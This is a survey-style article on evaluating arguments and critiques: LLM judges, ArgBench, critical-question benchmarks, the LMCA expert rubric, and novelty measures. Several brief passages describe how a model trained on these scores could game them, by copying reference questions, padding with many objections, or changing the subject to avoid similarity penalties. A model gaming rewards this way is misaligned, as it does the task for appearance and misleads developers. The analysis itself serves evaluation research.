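The best model, Llama-70B with three worked examples in its prompt, made the same choice as the crowd worker in 53% of pairs. Always answering "A" would have matched in 46% to 48%, depending on the branch. Llama's ranking was more informative than this small margin suggests, since its correlation with the human ranking was 0.47, compared with 0.10 for always choosing A.

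Ocampo and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 for Llama, which would normally mean moderate agreement beyond chance. But they report kappas of 0.41 to 0.44 for always answering "A", which should score zero on a measure that corrects for chance. The percentages and correlations are more reliable, but they are still hard to interpret because only one crowd worker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed.

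Llama's agreement with people was 53.0% for logical quality, 52.8% for rhetorical quality and 53.0% for dialectical quality. Ocampo and colleagues conclude that no kind of quality was harder than the others. Alternatively, the model may have made much the same judgement each time. In the basic prompt, it had to say which argument was "logically", "rhetorically" or "dialectically" stronger, and only that adverb changed. A longer prompt that spelled out the dimensions of each kind of quality made almost no difference.

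Judging the quality of arguments seems to be harder for models than other argument tasks. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks covering five skills: finding arguments in a text, identifying their perspectives, judging their quality, analysing their reasoning and writing new ones. Of the eleven models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best. It averaged 0.477 on the quality tasks, compared with 0.560 for reasoning, 0.597 for finding arguments and 0.664 for perspectives. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong labels and missed cases. Larger models also had less of an advantage over smaller ones in judging quality than in the other skills.

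These averages are not strictly comparable because the tasks differ in how many answers they allow, but adjusting for that makes the result on quality look worse. Five of the nine quality tasks have only two possible answers, and random guessing would score roughly 0.4 across the nine if the answers were evenly spread. One task uses the posts that Wachsmuth and colleagues rated. GPT-4.1 scored 0.504 on it without special training, and the best trained model scored 0.562, though disagreement among the experts limits how well any model could do.

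GPT-4.1 and the models that Ocampo and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well match human ratings more closely. A closer match would not help a developer whose ratings do not depend on what the author has already said.

### How an echo would score

Suppose a model rewrites the case for free buses in better prose and presents the result as its reply. The premises are as acceptable and relevant as the original's, and they support the conclusion equally well. The reply is probably clearer and better arranged. A rater who judges the reply by itself should score it at least as high as the original, and a rater who compares the two may well prefer the reply, much as Huber and Niklaus's reviewers usually preferred the rewritten essays.

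In principle, arguments that only echo earlier ones should score lower on global relevance. But Wachsmuth and colleagues had raters score each post by itself, not as a reply to a particular text, so a point could earn the same score however often people had already made it. Raters who first read the earlier discussion could apply the same definition and give repetition a lower score.

The same problem affects the marking of school essays. *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues) presents a rubric that includes using counterarguments, which is close to global sufficiency, and synthesising multiple sources. The public dataset left out the essay questions and the source texts that some pupils had used, so neither the human raters nor the models saw them. A pupil who paraphrased a source's rebuttal could therefore get the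 same credit as one who thought of it herself.

Comparing a reply with a reference answer only partly solves the problem. Ajjour and colleagues scored generated text by its similarity in meaning to a reference text, and average scores for the models and prompts they tried ranged only from 0.789 to 0.865. A counterargument gets no credit for a good point that the reference lacks, while a reply that only echoes an argument shares its topic and much of its vocabulary with any reference on the same subject.

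Ajjour and colleagues recognised that such scores were unreliable and hired three people to rate 400 machine-written counterarguments. The raters saw each reply next to the original argument and judged how well it countered that argument on a five-point scale, so an echo should score badly. The best model averaged 3.49 for countering and only 2.67 for relevance. But a rating for countering rewards only opposition, so a reply that agreed about free buses and added that the buses would spend less time at each stop would also score badly. The expert ratings in LMCA are of the same general kind.

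### Critical questions

A different approach, developed by the philosopher Douglas Walton and others, starts from the kind of argument someone has made. Walton catalogued the common patterns of everyday argument, which he called *argumentation schemes*, each with *critical questions* that test it. Someone who says you don't need sunscreen in May because Dr Smith says so is arguing from expert opinion. You can test this argument by asking whether Dr Smith is an expert in skin care, whether other experts agree and what Dr Smith actually said.

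The case for free buses follows another scheme, practical reasoning, in which a goal justifies an action. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) illustrates it with a call to raise the minimum wage to make the economy fairer. The critical questions are whether other goals conflict with this one, whether another action would achieve it better, what else the action would cause and whether it is feasible. Asking about other actions leads to the objection that new bus routes would help poor residents more, and asking about consequences leads to the qualification about full buses. A critical question shows where a contribution could go but does not supply it.

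*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) tests whether language models can produce critical questions. The dataset has 220 passages from political debates and online discussions, with 4,976 questions generated partly from Walton's templates and partly with a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question *Useful* if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, *Unhelpful* if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and *Invalid* if it could not challenge any of the arguments, for example because it rested on bad reasoning or only tested reading comprehension. About 61% of the questions were Useful, 23% Unhelpful and 16% Invalid. After three rounds of work on the guidelines, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.54.

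The annotators also had to label a question Invalid if it was so general that it would fit any text. "Are there trade-offs?" would fail, as would most of the vague reply that called free buses a nuanced issue. The benchmark therefore penalises generic remarks, which are among the most common imitations of a contribution and which few of the other measures detect.

It is worse at detecting a restatement phrased as a question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the eleven models tested, relied heavily on the pattern "What evidence supports the claim that ...?", completed with a claim from the passage. Such a question adds little beyond the choice of which claim to doubt, but Claude chose well enough that many of its questions counted as useful. Two Qwen models used a similar pattern and another stock question for half of their output, and they chose claims less well.

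Each model had to write three questions for each of 34 test passages. Averaged over three automatic scoring methods, 57% of Claude's questions counted as useful. The best of 13 teams reached 67.6% in a competition on the same data (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*). That score is not directly comparable with Claude's, because people evaluated the competition entries. The winning system generated questions and then selected among them (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*).

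Scoring the questions automatically proved difficult. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave language models the guidelines and had them label questions directly, agreement with people never exceeded a kappa of 0.1. Finding a question with the same meaning among those that people had already labelled, and copying its label, worked better. At first, two of the three best matching methods found no match for about 35% of new questions. They then added 1,326 labelled questions from the competition, which brought the average to almost 70 per test passage. About 5% of the useful questions still had no match, and agreement with the human labels was between 0.41 and 0.48 for the two better methods.

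On HiTZ's *Critical Questions Generation Leaderboard*, the public ranking for this benchmark, a question counts as Invalid if it doesn't closely match one on the reference list. This is tolerable for comparing models, since most unmatched questions are poor. It would do more harm as a training reward, because a model would get no reward for a good new question and would learn to ask the ones already on the list.

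## How do experts rate a critique of a particular text?

LMCA, the dataset of position texts and expert-rated critiques, handles critiques that merely echo a text better than older measures do. Its raters read each critique alongside the text it attacks and judge how much of that text it refutes. Restating the text refutes none of it, so such a critique should score close to zero however well written it is. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) sets out the rubric and tests how closely several raters agreed when applying it.

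### Rating arguments when nobody can settle the question

Cooper and colleagues built the dataset for what they call conceptual questions. Nobody has access to the answers or a widely accepted method for finding them, but people can make progress by debating arguments. Examples include whether humans have free will and whether the best theory of ethics is utilitarianism, which roughly holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Many practical disputes are also partly conceptual. For example, a city can count its bus passengers, but it can't use that count to decide how to weigh fairness against cost.

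The project assumes that an argument about such a question is easier to judge than the answer. Cooper and colleagues add that judging is easier if the rater knows what the argument is replying to, and sometimes if she rates one feature at a time. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could object that consequences are not all that matters, and describe cases in which most people's moral intuitions depend on something else. Or he could object that the theory has problems when the amounts of welfare are infinite. A reader with no settled view of utilitarianism can still see that the objection from intuition is more central to the theory, and that the one about infinity is harder to dispute. If Alice has said that she is discussing only finite cases, the objection about infinity is almost irrelevant.

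As evidence, Cooper and colleagues note that philosophers have settled few of their large disputes, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This supports only part of the assumption, because LMCA's raters have to judge whether an objection succeeds, and two camps can disagree about that even when they agree that the objection matters.

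### What the raters read

The 2025 paper covers 442 position texts, of which 168 come from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. The rest include philosophy coursework, texts written mainly by models and a few that the team wrote by hand. The texts deal with ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety, among other subjects, and range from a single line to essays of many pages.

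Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The team generated many, had its best judge models rate them, and kept some on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. These are difficult cases, so the average score is a poor measure of how good a model's critiques usually are.

Raters do not see who or what wrote a critique. When the text and critique are short, a rating takes 5 to 15 minutes on average, and *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the team's announcement of an early release, mentions some that took more than half an hour.

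The dataset has grown since the paper, which reports 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives totals for August 2026 of 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. At ten minutes each, that many ratings would take over 350 hours. Outside researchers may work with fewer texts and critiques. For example, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used 763 critiques of 287 texts. According to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes benchmark results, the dataset is not public, but researchers can request access from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Cooper and Oesterheld work.

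### The seven ratings

Each rating runs from 0 to 1.

| Rating | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | If the claims under attack were false, how much of the position would fall? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader pin down what the critique means? |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument? |
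| Single issue | Does the critique focus on one issue? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

A high score for dead weight is bad. The single-issue rating describes a critique without counting for or against it.

A critique's centrality depends on how the text's claims support its conclusion. Suppose a text argues that A and B each have a 50% chance of being true, independently, and that either would make C true, so C is 75% likely. A critique that disproves A lowers the probability of C to 50%. This removes a third of the support for C, so the critique's centrality is about 1/3. A critique that attacks both A and B has a centrality of 1.

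Strength is the share of a reader's confidence in the attacked claims that the critique should remove. Multiplying strength by the share of the case that rests on those claims gives the share of the whole position that the critique refutes. Suppose that half of the case for abolishing fares rests on fairness, and that pointing out how few buses the poorest districts have should remove 60% of a reader's confidence in that half. (Both figures are invented.) The objection then refutes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the position, so a reader who had been fully convinced should now be 70% convinced.

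Cooper and colleagues compare ratings only by the product of centrality and strength, because raters who make the same overall judgement can score the two factors differently. For example, a critique might say that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, lacks an extremely important property. The critique shows that the property is missing, but the property is in fact unimportant. Two raters may agree that this critique does little damage but disagree about its target. One may take the target to be the merits of approval voting and rate the critique central but weak. The other may take it to be the narrow claim about the property and rate the critique strong but peripheral.

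The ratings of a real critique of approval voting show the same pattern. One reason the position text gives for the system is that voters can express their preferences honestly, without voting strategically. The critique gives the example of Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is confident that C will lose but fears that B will beat A, she should vote for A alone, so she has to think strategically. Four raters scored the critique's strength from 0.55 to 0.94, but the product of each rater's two ratings falls between 0.21 and 0.34, and their overall scores fall between 0.27 and 0.35.

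Adding a failed objection to a successful one leaves the product of centrality and strength unchanged, which matters if the product is used as a reward. If a critique refutes a claim with a centrality of 0.4, its strength is 1 and the product is 0.4. If the critic then attacks everything else in the text and fails, centrality rises to 1, strength falls to 0.4, and the product is still 0.4. A critic could therefore make ten objections in the hope that one succeeds, and the failed ones would lower only the correctness and overall scores.

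The rater sets the overall score by starting with the product and adjusting it for insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material. Good writing and insight might raise a critique's score from 0.5 to 0.6. A complete refutation that is unclear, rambling and full of errors might get only 0.5.

### Generic complaints and empty phrases

Under the rubric, a critique should generally get a strength of zero if its only objection is that the position does not justify its claims. That objection applies to almost any text, so it gives no reason to doubt a particular one. Naming a specific unsupported claim is a little better, but the critique still gets a low score unless the claim looks doubtful from the start. Explaining why the claim is false scores far higher. An appeal to authority, such as noting that most philosophers reject a view, adds nothing to strength.

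A remark can also be true and relevant but "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the position must already know it. In the rubric's example, a text recommends a policy because of some advantage, and a critic replies that the policy could have downsides but doesn't name any. That critique should probably get a strength of zero. The vague reply to the case for free buses, which mentions trade-offs without naming them, is almost the same.

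Empty phrases count as dead weight. For example, a complaint that the text ignores the "nuanced complexities of the issue" is dead weight unless the critic says which complexities and why they matter. A comment purely about tone is usually dead weight too. Experts mark down a bad argument for strength and correctness, but they don't count it as dead weight, because it is at least an attempt to show that the position is wrong.

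A separate rating for empty material is sensible because padding can sway experts. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) lengthened 10 reviews of scientific papers without adding content and ran a randomised trial to test whether evaluators would score the longer versions higher. *WarrantScore* (2026) reports that they tended to. LMCA's dead weight rating would catch only some of this padding, because it doesn't count mere wordiness or needlessly detailed explanation. A critique that makes one good point at three times the necessary length can still have a dead weight of zero.

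Under the rubric, how confidently a critic writes also doesn't by itself affect a critique's strength. "X is wrong for these reasons" and "X may not hold for these reasons" are equally strong if the reasons are the same, although the bolder version may lose marks for correctness.

Raters also have to read the position fairly literally. If a text says only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, the objection that the first system elects more extreme candidates has a centrality of zero, because the text doesn't say that system is better overall. Where a text is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. So a critic must often refute several readings to score well, and gains little by attacking a weak version of the argument.

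### One argument and two critiques

A common view in ethics is that no conclusion about what someone ought to do follows from purely factual premises. One position text presents a short argument about P. G. Wodehouse characters as a refutation of this view. The first premise is that one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to the text, both premises are factual, since the first is about what a person believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true, and the conclusion follows from them.

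One critique accepts that the argument is valid but objects that the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The word appears in that premise only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia thinks, so someone who believes that nobody ought to do anything could accept the report without contradiction.

Another critique begins in almost the same words and then objects to the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. For the argument to work, that premise has to cover her moral beliefs, so it must imply the moral claim that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The same three experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

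All three gave both critiques the maximum for centrality, because the text fails if either premise contains a hidden "ought". Both critiques also got full or nearly full marks for clarity, and neither contains dead weight. But the failed critique got between 0 and 0.1 for strength, while the successful one got 1. A reader who looks for a clear objection to an essential premise could easily mistake the failed critique for a good one, as the model Claude Opus 4 did when it rated that critique 0.9.

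### Scoring a judge against the experts

The obvious measure of how well a model or a second person reproduces the experts' ratings is the average squared difference, but a judge can lower this error by giving cautious scores as well as by judging better. Suppose the experts had rated every critique either 0 or 1, and a judge picked the right rating 80% of the time. If it answered 0 or 1, its average squared error would be 0.20. If it answered 0.17 or 0.83 instead, the error would fall to about 0.16, although the judge would be no better at telling good critiques from bad. Only a few of the leading models Cooper and colleagues tried in 2025 did better on this measure than a program that always answers with the average overall score.

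The paper's main alternative is the *weighted pairwise ranking error*. It uses only the overall scores, and compares only critiques of the same text. If *r*_i and *r*_j are the expert's scores for two critiques and *r*_i is higher, the cost for that pair is

- 0 if the model also scores *i* higher,
- *r*_i − *r*_j if the model scores *j* higher,
- (*r*_i − *r*_j) / 2 if the model scores them equally.

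The costs are averaged over all the pairs for a text, and then over all the texts.

Suppose the expert gives three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model gives them 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. The model correctly puts the best critique above both of the others. It ranks the worst above the middle one, which the expert scored 0.4 higher, so that pair costs 0.4. With three pairs, the error is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. If the model had given the middle and worst critiques the same score, the pair would have cost 0.2 and the error would have been about 0.07. (For ties, the formula printed in the paper halves the difference between the model's own scores, which is always zero. This appears to be a slip, because the paper's worked example halves the expert's difference.)

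Weighting the mistakes makes sense because an expert who scores two critiques 0.45 and 0.43 barely prefers one to the other, and may have the order wrong. But the measure ignores absolute quality. A model that gave the same three critiques 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would have no error, even though one of them is nearly worthless. Someone who wants to know whether a model has written a strong critique needs the score itself to be accurate.

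Cooper and colleagues therefore also use a *custom weighted loss*, which adds up the weighted absolute differences between two sets of ratings. The overall score has a weight of 0.5, the product of centrality and strength 0.2, clarity and correctness 0.1 each, and dead weight and single issue 0.05 each. If the expert rates clarity below 0.5, only clarity and the overall score count, with equal weights, because an expert who doesn't understand a critique cannot reliably judge the rest.

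For example, Cooper gave the failed critique about Aunt Dahlia 0 for overall quality, strength and correctness. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 0.9 and 1, and matched her ratings on everything else, so its loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. Chi Nguyen, another rater, differed from Cooper by 0.05 on overall quality and 0.1 on strength, for a loss of 0.045.

For the enlarged dataset, Epoch AI reports a simpler score, which is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The team estimates that even an ideal judge would score no higher than about 85 because the human ratings are noisy.

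### How closely the raters agree

Cooper and Oesterheld both rated 209 of the paper's critiques. On the custom loss, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average. Nguyen and Alexander Kastner each rated over 100 of the same critiques as Cooper, and their ratings differed from hers by an average of 0.151 and 0.159, respectively. For comparison, two raters who differed by 0.2 on both the overall score and the product, and agreed on everything else, would be 0.14 apart.

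The team also ran a closer test on 52 critiques of 19 texts. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all of them, and two others rated some. The raters first worked without seeing one another's ratings, then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings. They agreed to change a rating only for reasons to do with the text or critique. Their initial scores differed from the eventual average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their scores after the discussion differed by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.169, and later models have come closer.

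Some of that closeness arises because each rater's final scores are part of the average. Colleagues who talk for eight hours may also converge without noticing, whatever they agreed beforehand. Independent ratings are therefore a better guide to how closely a new expert would agree.

Part of the disagreement came from carelessness. Before the meetings, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings in the test, and this alone reduced their distance from the eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best judge models while rechecking, but the team felt that the second look helped far more than the models did. When raters differed widely on correctness, it was often because one of them had misjudged at a glance how much of a critique was true.

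On one critique, raters who held opposite views about its conclusion largely agreed on its strength. The project's premise predicts results like this, though one case is not much evidence. In nearly all the large disagreements, discussion brought every pair of raters within 0.3 of each other. Three disagreements remained large, each for a different reason.

One disagreement was about interpretation, and each side still found the other's reading implausible. Cooper and colleagues think differing interpretations are perhaps the largest source of stubborn disagreement in the dataset. A vague critique may point towards a good objection that the rater already has in mind, and she then has to decide whether the critic has made it. Cooper and colleagues found this especially common with critiques by language models, which sometimes made a correct point and then showed that they had misunderstood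 it.

Raters also disagreed about a critique that appeals to an intuition. The position text argues that lack of money does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed them at birth. According to the critique, it is odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk, when both live under the same constraint. Three raters found this persuasive and gave the critique 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall, while Cooper gave it 0.35.

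The last was about what the author had already taken into account. The text proposes that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique replies that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Anyone who proposes forced relocation must know that it overrides people's choices, so the author may have already considered this objection. But the text never mentions that right. The overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.

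Background knowledge raises a similar problem. One text argues that choosing an embryo that will grow into a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the fact that the child would otherwise not have existed, and on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. Many people find that view attractive at first, but philosophers have raised well-known difficulties for it. A rater who takes the critique as it stands will score it fairly high, while one who has those difficulties in mind will score it lower. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance these two approaches but did not always agree on how. Longer position texts would help, since a text that covers more of the debate leaves less doubt about what its author already knows.

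### How far one can rely on the ratings

The dataset depends heavily on Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 version. It contains 2,140 ratings, so at least 782 critiques, more than half, have only one. Averaging several people's ratings softens an unusual judgement, such as Cooper's on freedom, but when she is the only rater, her judgement becomes the standard and a model loses marks for disagreeing with it. The other raters are her colleagues and associates, and Cooper et al. accept that different raters might have produced different results.

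The ranking error is only informative when a text has both good and bad critiques. In the 2025 version, 163 of the 442 texts had only one rated critique, and many others had only bad ones. If an expert gives three poor critiques 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, even a model that gets the order completely wrong has an error of only about 0.05. A low average error over all texts therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model recognises a strong objection.

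A judge could also do well by recognising the team's prose style, because critiques by models are disproportionately weak and the long ones the team wrote are almost always strong. The raters aren't told when a model wrote a critique, but they can often tell, and this may affect their ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that a model judge trained on the ratings still outperformed its untrained version after the critiques were reworded, so it had not simply memorised their wording. It could still have relied on other superficial features that survive rewording.

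### Replies that do not object

LMCA's scores measure refutation, so they largely miss two of the ways a reply can add to an argument. A qualification gets some credit for showing that the conclusion fails in certain cases, but the rubric lowers centrality if those cases are marginal, and lowers strength somewhat if the author could escape the objection with a minor and obvious change. Yet a qualification is often useful because the author can make such a change. In the case for free buses, the author can address the warning about full buses in a few words, which improves her argument. The rubric makes an exception for proposed methods and experiments, where a loophole counts in full even if it is easy to close, and a generous rater might treat a bus policy the same way.

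An extension, such as the reply about faster boarding, poses no problem for the author's position, so its overall score should be zero, the same as for empty praise. Raters could presumably judge how much a new reason should raise a reader's confidence, as they now judge how much an objection should lower it, but LMCA does not include such a rating.

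## How can one measure what a reply adds that was not already there?

A measure of new content could credit extensions, which LMCA does not, as well as qualifications and critiques, but it has to specify a baseline. It could count a point as new if the position text does not already make it, or only if a language model would not have made it anyway in an ordinary reply. The warning that free buses may fill up at rush hour is new compared with a position text that never mentions crowding, but hardly new compared with ordinary replies, since almost any current model would presumably raise it.

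### Comparing a reply with the position text

The most direct method is to break both texts into claims and see which ones match. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, does this with reviews of scientific papers. A language model reads each review and lists the problems it raises, with a quotation and a one-sentence paraphrase for each. In a separate step, the model sees the lists from all the reviews of one paper and groups claims that state the same problem in the same part of the paper. If A and B are the sets of problems in two reviews, their overlap is

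|A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|),

which is the number of shared problems divided by the size of the smaller set.

For a reply, it makes more sense to divide by the number of claims it contains. Suppose a position text makes four claims, and a reply restates all four before adding six of its own. Gusev's formula gives 4/4, or complete overlap, although six of the reply's ten claims are new. The share of new claims can also mislead, because a critic who fairly restates the four claims and then makes one excellent objection gets only 1/5. Counting new claims instead removes that penalty but rewards a reply for making many small points.

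The extraction step seems reliable, since the model found 96.7% of the 1,930 criticisms that people had identified in a set of reviews. Gusev checked the grouping step only against other models, and the measured overlap ranged from about 11% to 15% depending on the model used. Comparisons between groups of reviews are therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves. Wording has little effect on the measured overlap, which rose by only half a percentage point when a model polished pairs of human reviews without changing their points.

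Matching is harder when the texts argue with each other. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, had four models debate 71 motions from a university debating championship, in six languages. Each debate had eight turns, and a fifth model broke each turn into about four arguments. Lai then used an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The score for an argument *a* is its similarity to the closest argument *b* from an earlier turn:

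*r*(*a*) = max over *b* of cos(*a*, *b*).

The claim that the quality of art "can be assessed objectively" and a later claim that it "can be evaluated objectively" scored 0.997. The average score over all turns after the first was 0.66 in English and 0.71 in Chinese.

Those averages don't show how much repetition a reader would notice, so annotators also compared English and Chinese arguments with earlier ones from the same debate. They rated each argument on a four-step scale: new, topically related, partial repetition or extension, and substantive repetition. After weighting the sample to represent all the debates, Lai estimates that about 55% of arguments in both languages fell into the last two categories. Substantive repetition made up 21% in English and 17% in Chinese. These two figures are closer to the share of echoes, because the 55% includes extensions.

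The similarity score was a poor guide to these labels. It ranked an argument that people had called repeated above one that they had not 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is probably because a good answer resembles the argument it answers. Lai had DeepSeek-Chat classify 200 of the most similar pairs by function, and it labelled 35% of the later arguments as rebuttals, 36.5% as refinements or extensions, and only 28.5% as redundant restatements. A chat model penalised for similarity could easily learn to change the subject instead of answering the argument.

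DeepSeek-Chat's own labels should also be treated with caution. When it rated 200 pairs on the annotators' scale, it labeled 167 as new, while the annotators had labeled none as new. The model and the annotators agreed more on which pairs were more repetitive than on the point at which a pair counts as repetitive.

### Comparing a reply with other replies

A point can be absent from the position text and still appear in every model's reply. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with essays on public questions. The human essays came from 195 *New York Times* online debates between invited contributors and 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. Five models from different companies answered the same questions.

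A judge model extracted one main argument and a list of supporting arguments from each essay. One of the researchers checked the extractions for 30 human essays and found that all the extracted arguments were in the text and no important ones were missing. The judge then compared pairs of arguments of the same kind within a debate and gave each pair one of four labels.

| Label | Example of two main arguments |
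|---|---|
| Equivalent | Both say that makers and regulators of internet-connected devices must build in security and protect privacy. |
| Strong overlap | Both want people to eat fish from lower in the food chain, but one also calls for regulation and transparency. |
| Weak overlap | One says that a well-planned vegan diet is healthy for most people. The other says that it doesn't suit everyone's biology. |
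| Different | One calls tradable carbon permits ineffective and unfair. The other calls them the only feasible way to cut emissions. |

Two researchers labelled 100 pairs and reached a kappa of 0.61 on the four labels. When they merged the two higher labels into one and the two lower labels into another, kappa rose to 0.80, and the judge model agreed with each researcher on 93% of pairs.

An argument is *unique* if no other argument from the same group in the same debate is equivalent to it or strongly overlaps with it. Larger groups contain more chances of a match, so Kim, Chang and colleagues calculate the share of unique arguments one would expect in a random sample of *m* arguments from each group. If a group has *N* arguments and argument *i* matches *d*_i others, the chance that a sample containing *i* includes none of its matches is

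C(*N* − 1 − *d*_i, *m* − 1) / C(*N* − 1, *m* − 1),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Averaging this over all the arguments gives the unique rate. Suppose nine people write essays, two make the same main argument and the other seven all differ. In a sample of five, each of the matching arguments has a C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70 chance of appearing without its twin. The unique rate is then (7 + 2 × 0.5) / 9, or about 89%.

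In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. The figures for *Boston Review* were 78.6% and 18.4%. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping essential hygiene while giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Only two of the nine human contributors argued anything similar. Others wrote about religious purification or how standards of cleanliness differ between cultures.

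Part of the gap comes from the study's design. The researchers sampled each model several times but kept one representative answer, which discards the model's rarer arguments. Editors who invite contributors to a debate presumably also look for people who will disagree. This selection matters less for supporting arguments, because the researchers compared those only among essays with the same main argument, in 16 debates. Among those essays, 41.0% of people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

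Asking a model for a varied set of essays raised the share of unique main arguments in its set to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. But a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. The five models together produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made.

In another condition, which is closer to asking a model to extend someone's argument, the models had to write the essay from a contributor's main argument, a short biography and a description of the tone. When five models worked from the same contributor, only 6.8% of their supporting arguments were unique. So an extension can be new to the author but much the same as what any other model would have offered. The models' shared reasons also tended to be general, such as the wider consequences of a security breach, while people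 more often named a particular case or a specific remedy such as stronger passwords.

Existing evaluators are unlikely to steer models away from common arguments. Kim, Chang and colleagues had six automatic evaluators score essays with common and unique arguments, and all six favoured the common ones, though in one comparison the difference was not statistically significant. One evaluator, a judge model using the fifteen quality dimensions of Wachsmuth and colleagues, favoured common arguments in 62% of debates for human essays and 64% for the models' essays. Widely shared arguments may often be better, but a developer who trained a model on such scores would reward them whether or not they were.

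In peer review, one can directly count what another reply adds. Gusev found that in the 2026 cycle of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, a third review of a paper raised an average of 6.12 problems that the other two had missed. In the 2027 cycle, the average fell to 5.46. The number of problems per review barely changed, but overlap between pairs of reviews rose from 12.0% to 21.3%. Reviews that a detector flagged as model-written overlapped more than the others. Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, which may reflect undetected use of models or something else.

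A developer could use the same method to count the claims in a reply that are missing from a collection of ordinary replies, but the collection has to be large. If a baseline model makes a certain point in one reply out of ten, five sampled replies will all lack it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the developer will wrongly count the point as new. With 30 replies, the chance falls to about 4%.

Embedding whole texts and comparing the embeddings takes less work. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports an average similarity of 0.882 between AI reviews of the same paper, against 0.811 for human ones. This measure reflects both wording and content, so it can't show whether two reviews raise the same problem. Comparing reviews of different papers is more informative, because it picks up generic remarks. Reviews by GPT-5.1 had a similarity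 of 0.646 across papers, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers.

### Value Over Language Model

One can use a model's own probabilities to find out what it would have been likely to write, instead of collecting many ordinary replies. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) adapts a baseball statistic that compares a player with a readily available replacement. Here the replacement is a document that a language model writes from a bare description of the task, such as the headline of a news article.

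1. The model writes a reference document from the task description alone.
2. It extracts *K* facts from the document under test and the same number from the reference.
3. It writes a new version of each document from the task description and the extracted facts, at about the original length.
4. It scores each new version by how probable the text would be to a model that had seen only the task description.
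5. A statistical test compares the two sets of scores. If the document's scores are lower than the reference's, the program deletes a fact from each list and returns to step 3. Otherwise it stops.

If *i* facts remain when it stops, the result is 1 − *i*/*K*.

The score in step 4 is the average log-probability per token, a token being a word or part of a word. For a reconstruction of *n* tokens and a task description *T*, it is

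*s* = (1/*n*) × Σ log P(token *j* | *T*, earlier tokens).

A score of −1.2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−1.2, or 0.30, for each token, and −1.6 corresponds to 0.20. The program scores only reconstructions in the model's own prose, never the original document, so that an unusual writing style isn't mistaken for unusual content.

Extraction and reconstruction both vary from run to run, so for a single document Sharma, Joachims and Dean used eight extractions with eight reconstructions of each. This gives 64 scores for the document, and they used another 64 for the reference. The Mann-Whitney test compares every document score with every reference score, 4,096 pairs in all, and counts how often the document's score is lower. If the two sets did not differ, that would happen in about half of the pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, the test detects a difference once the share reaches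 roughly 58%.

Suppose a document yields ten facts, and the program deletes them one at a time, each time choosing the most surprising one, meaning the fact whose removal raises the score most. In the invented figures below, the reference's average score stays near −1.20.

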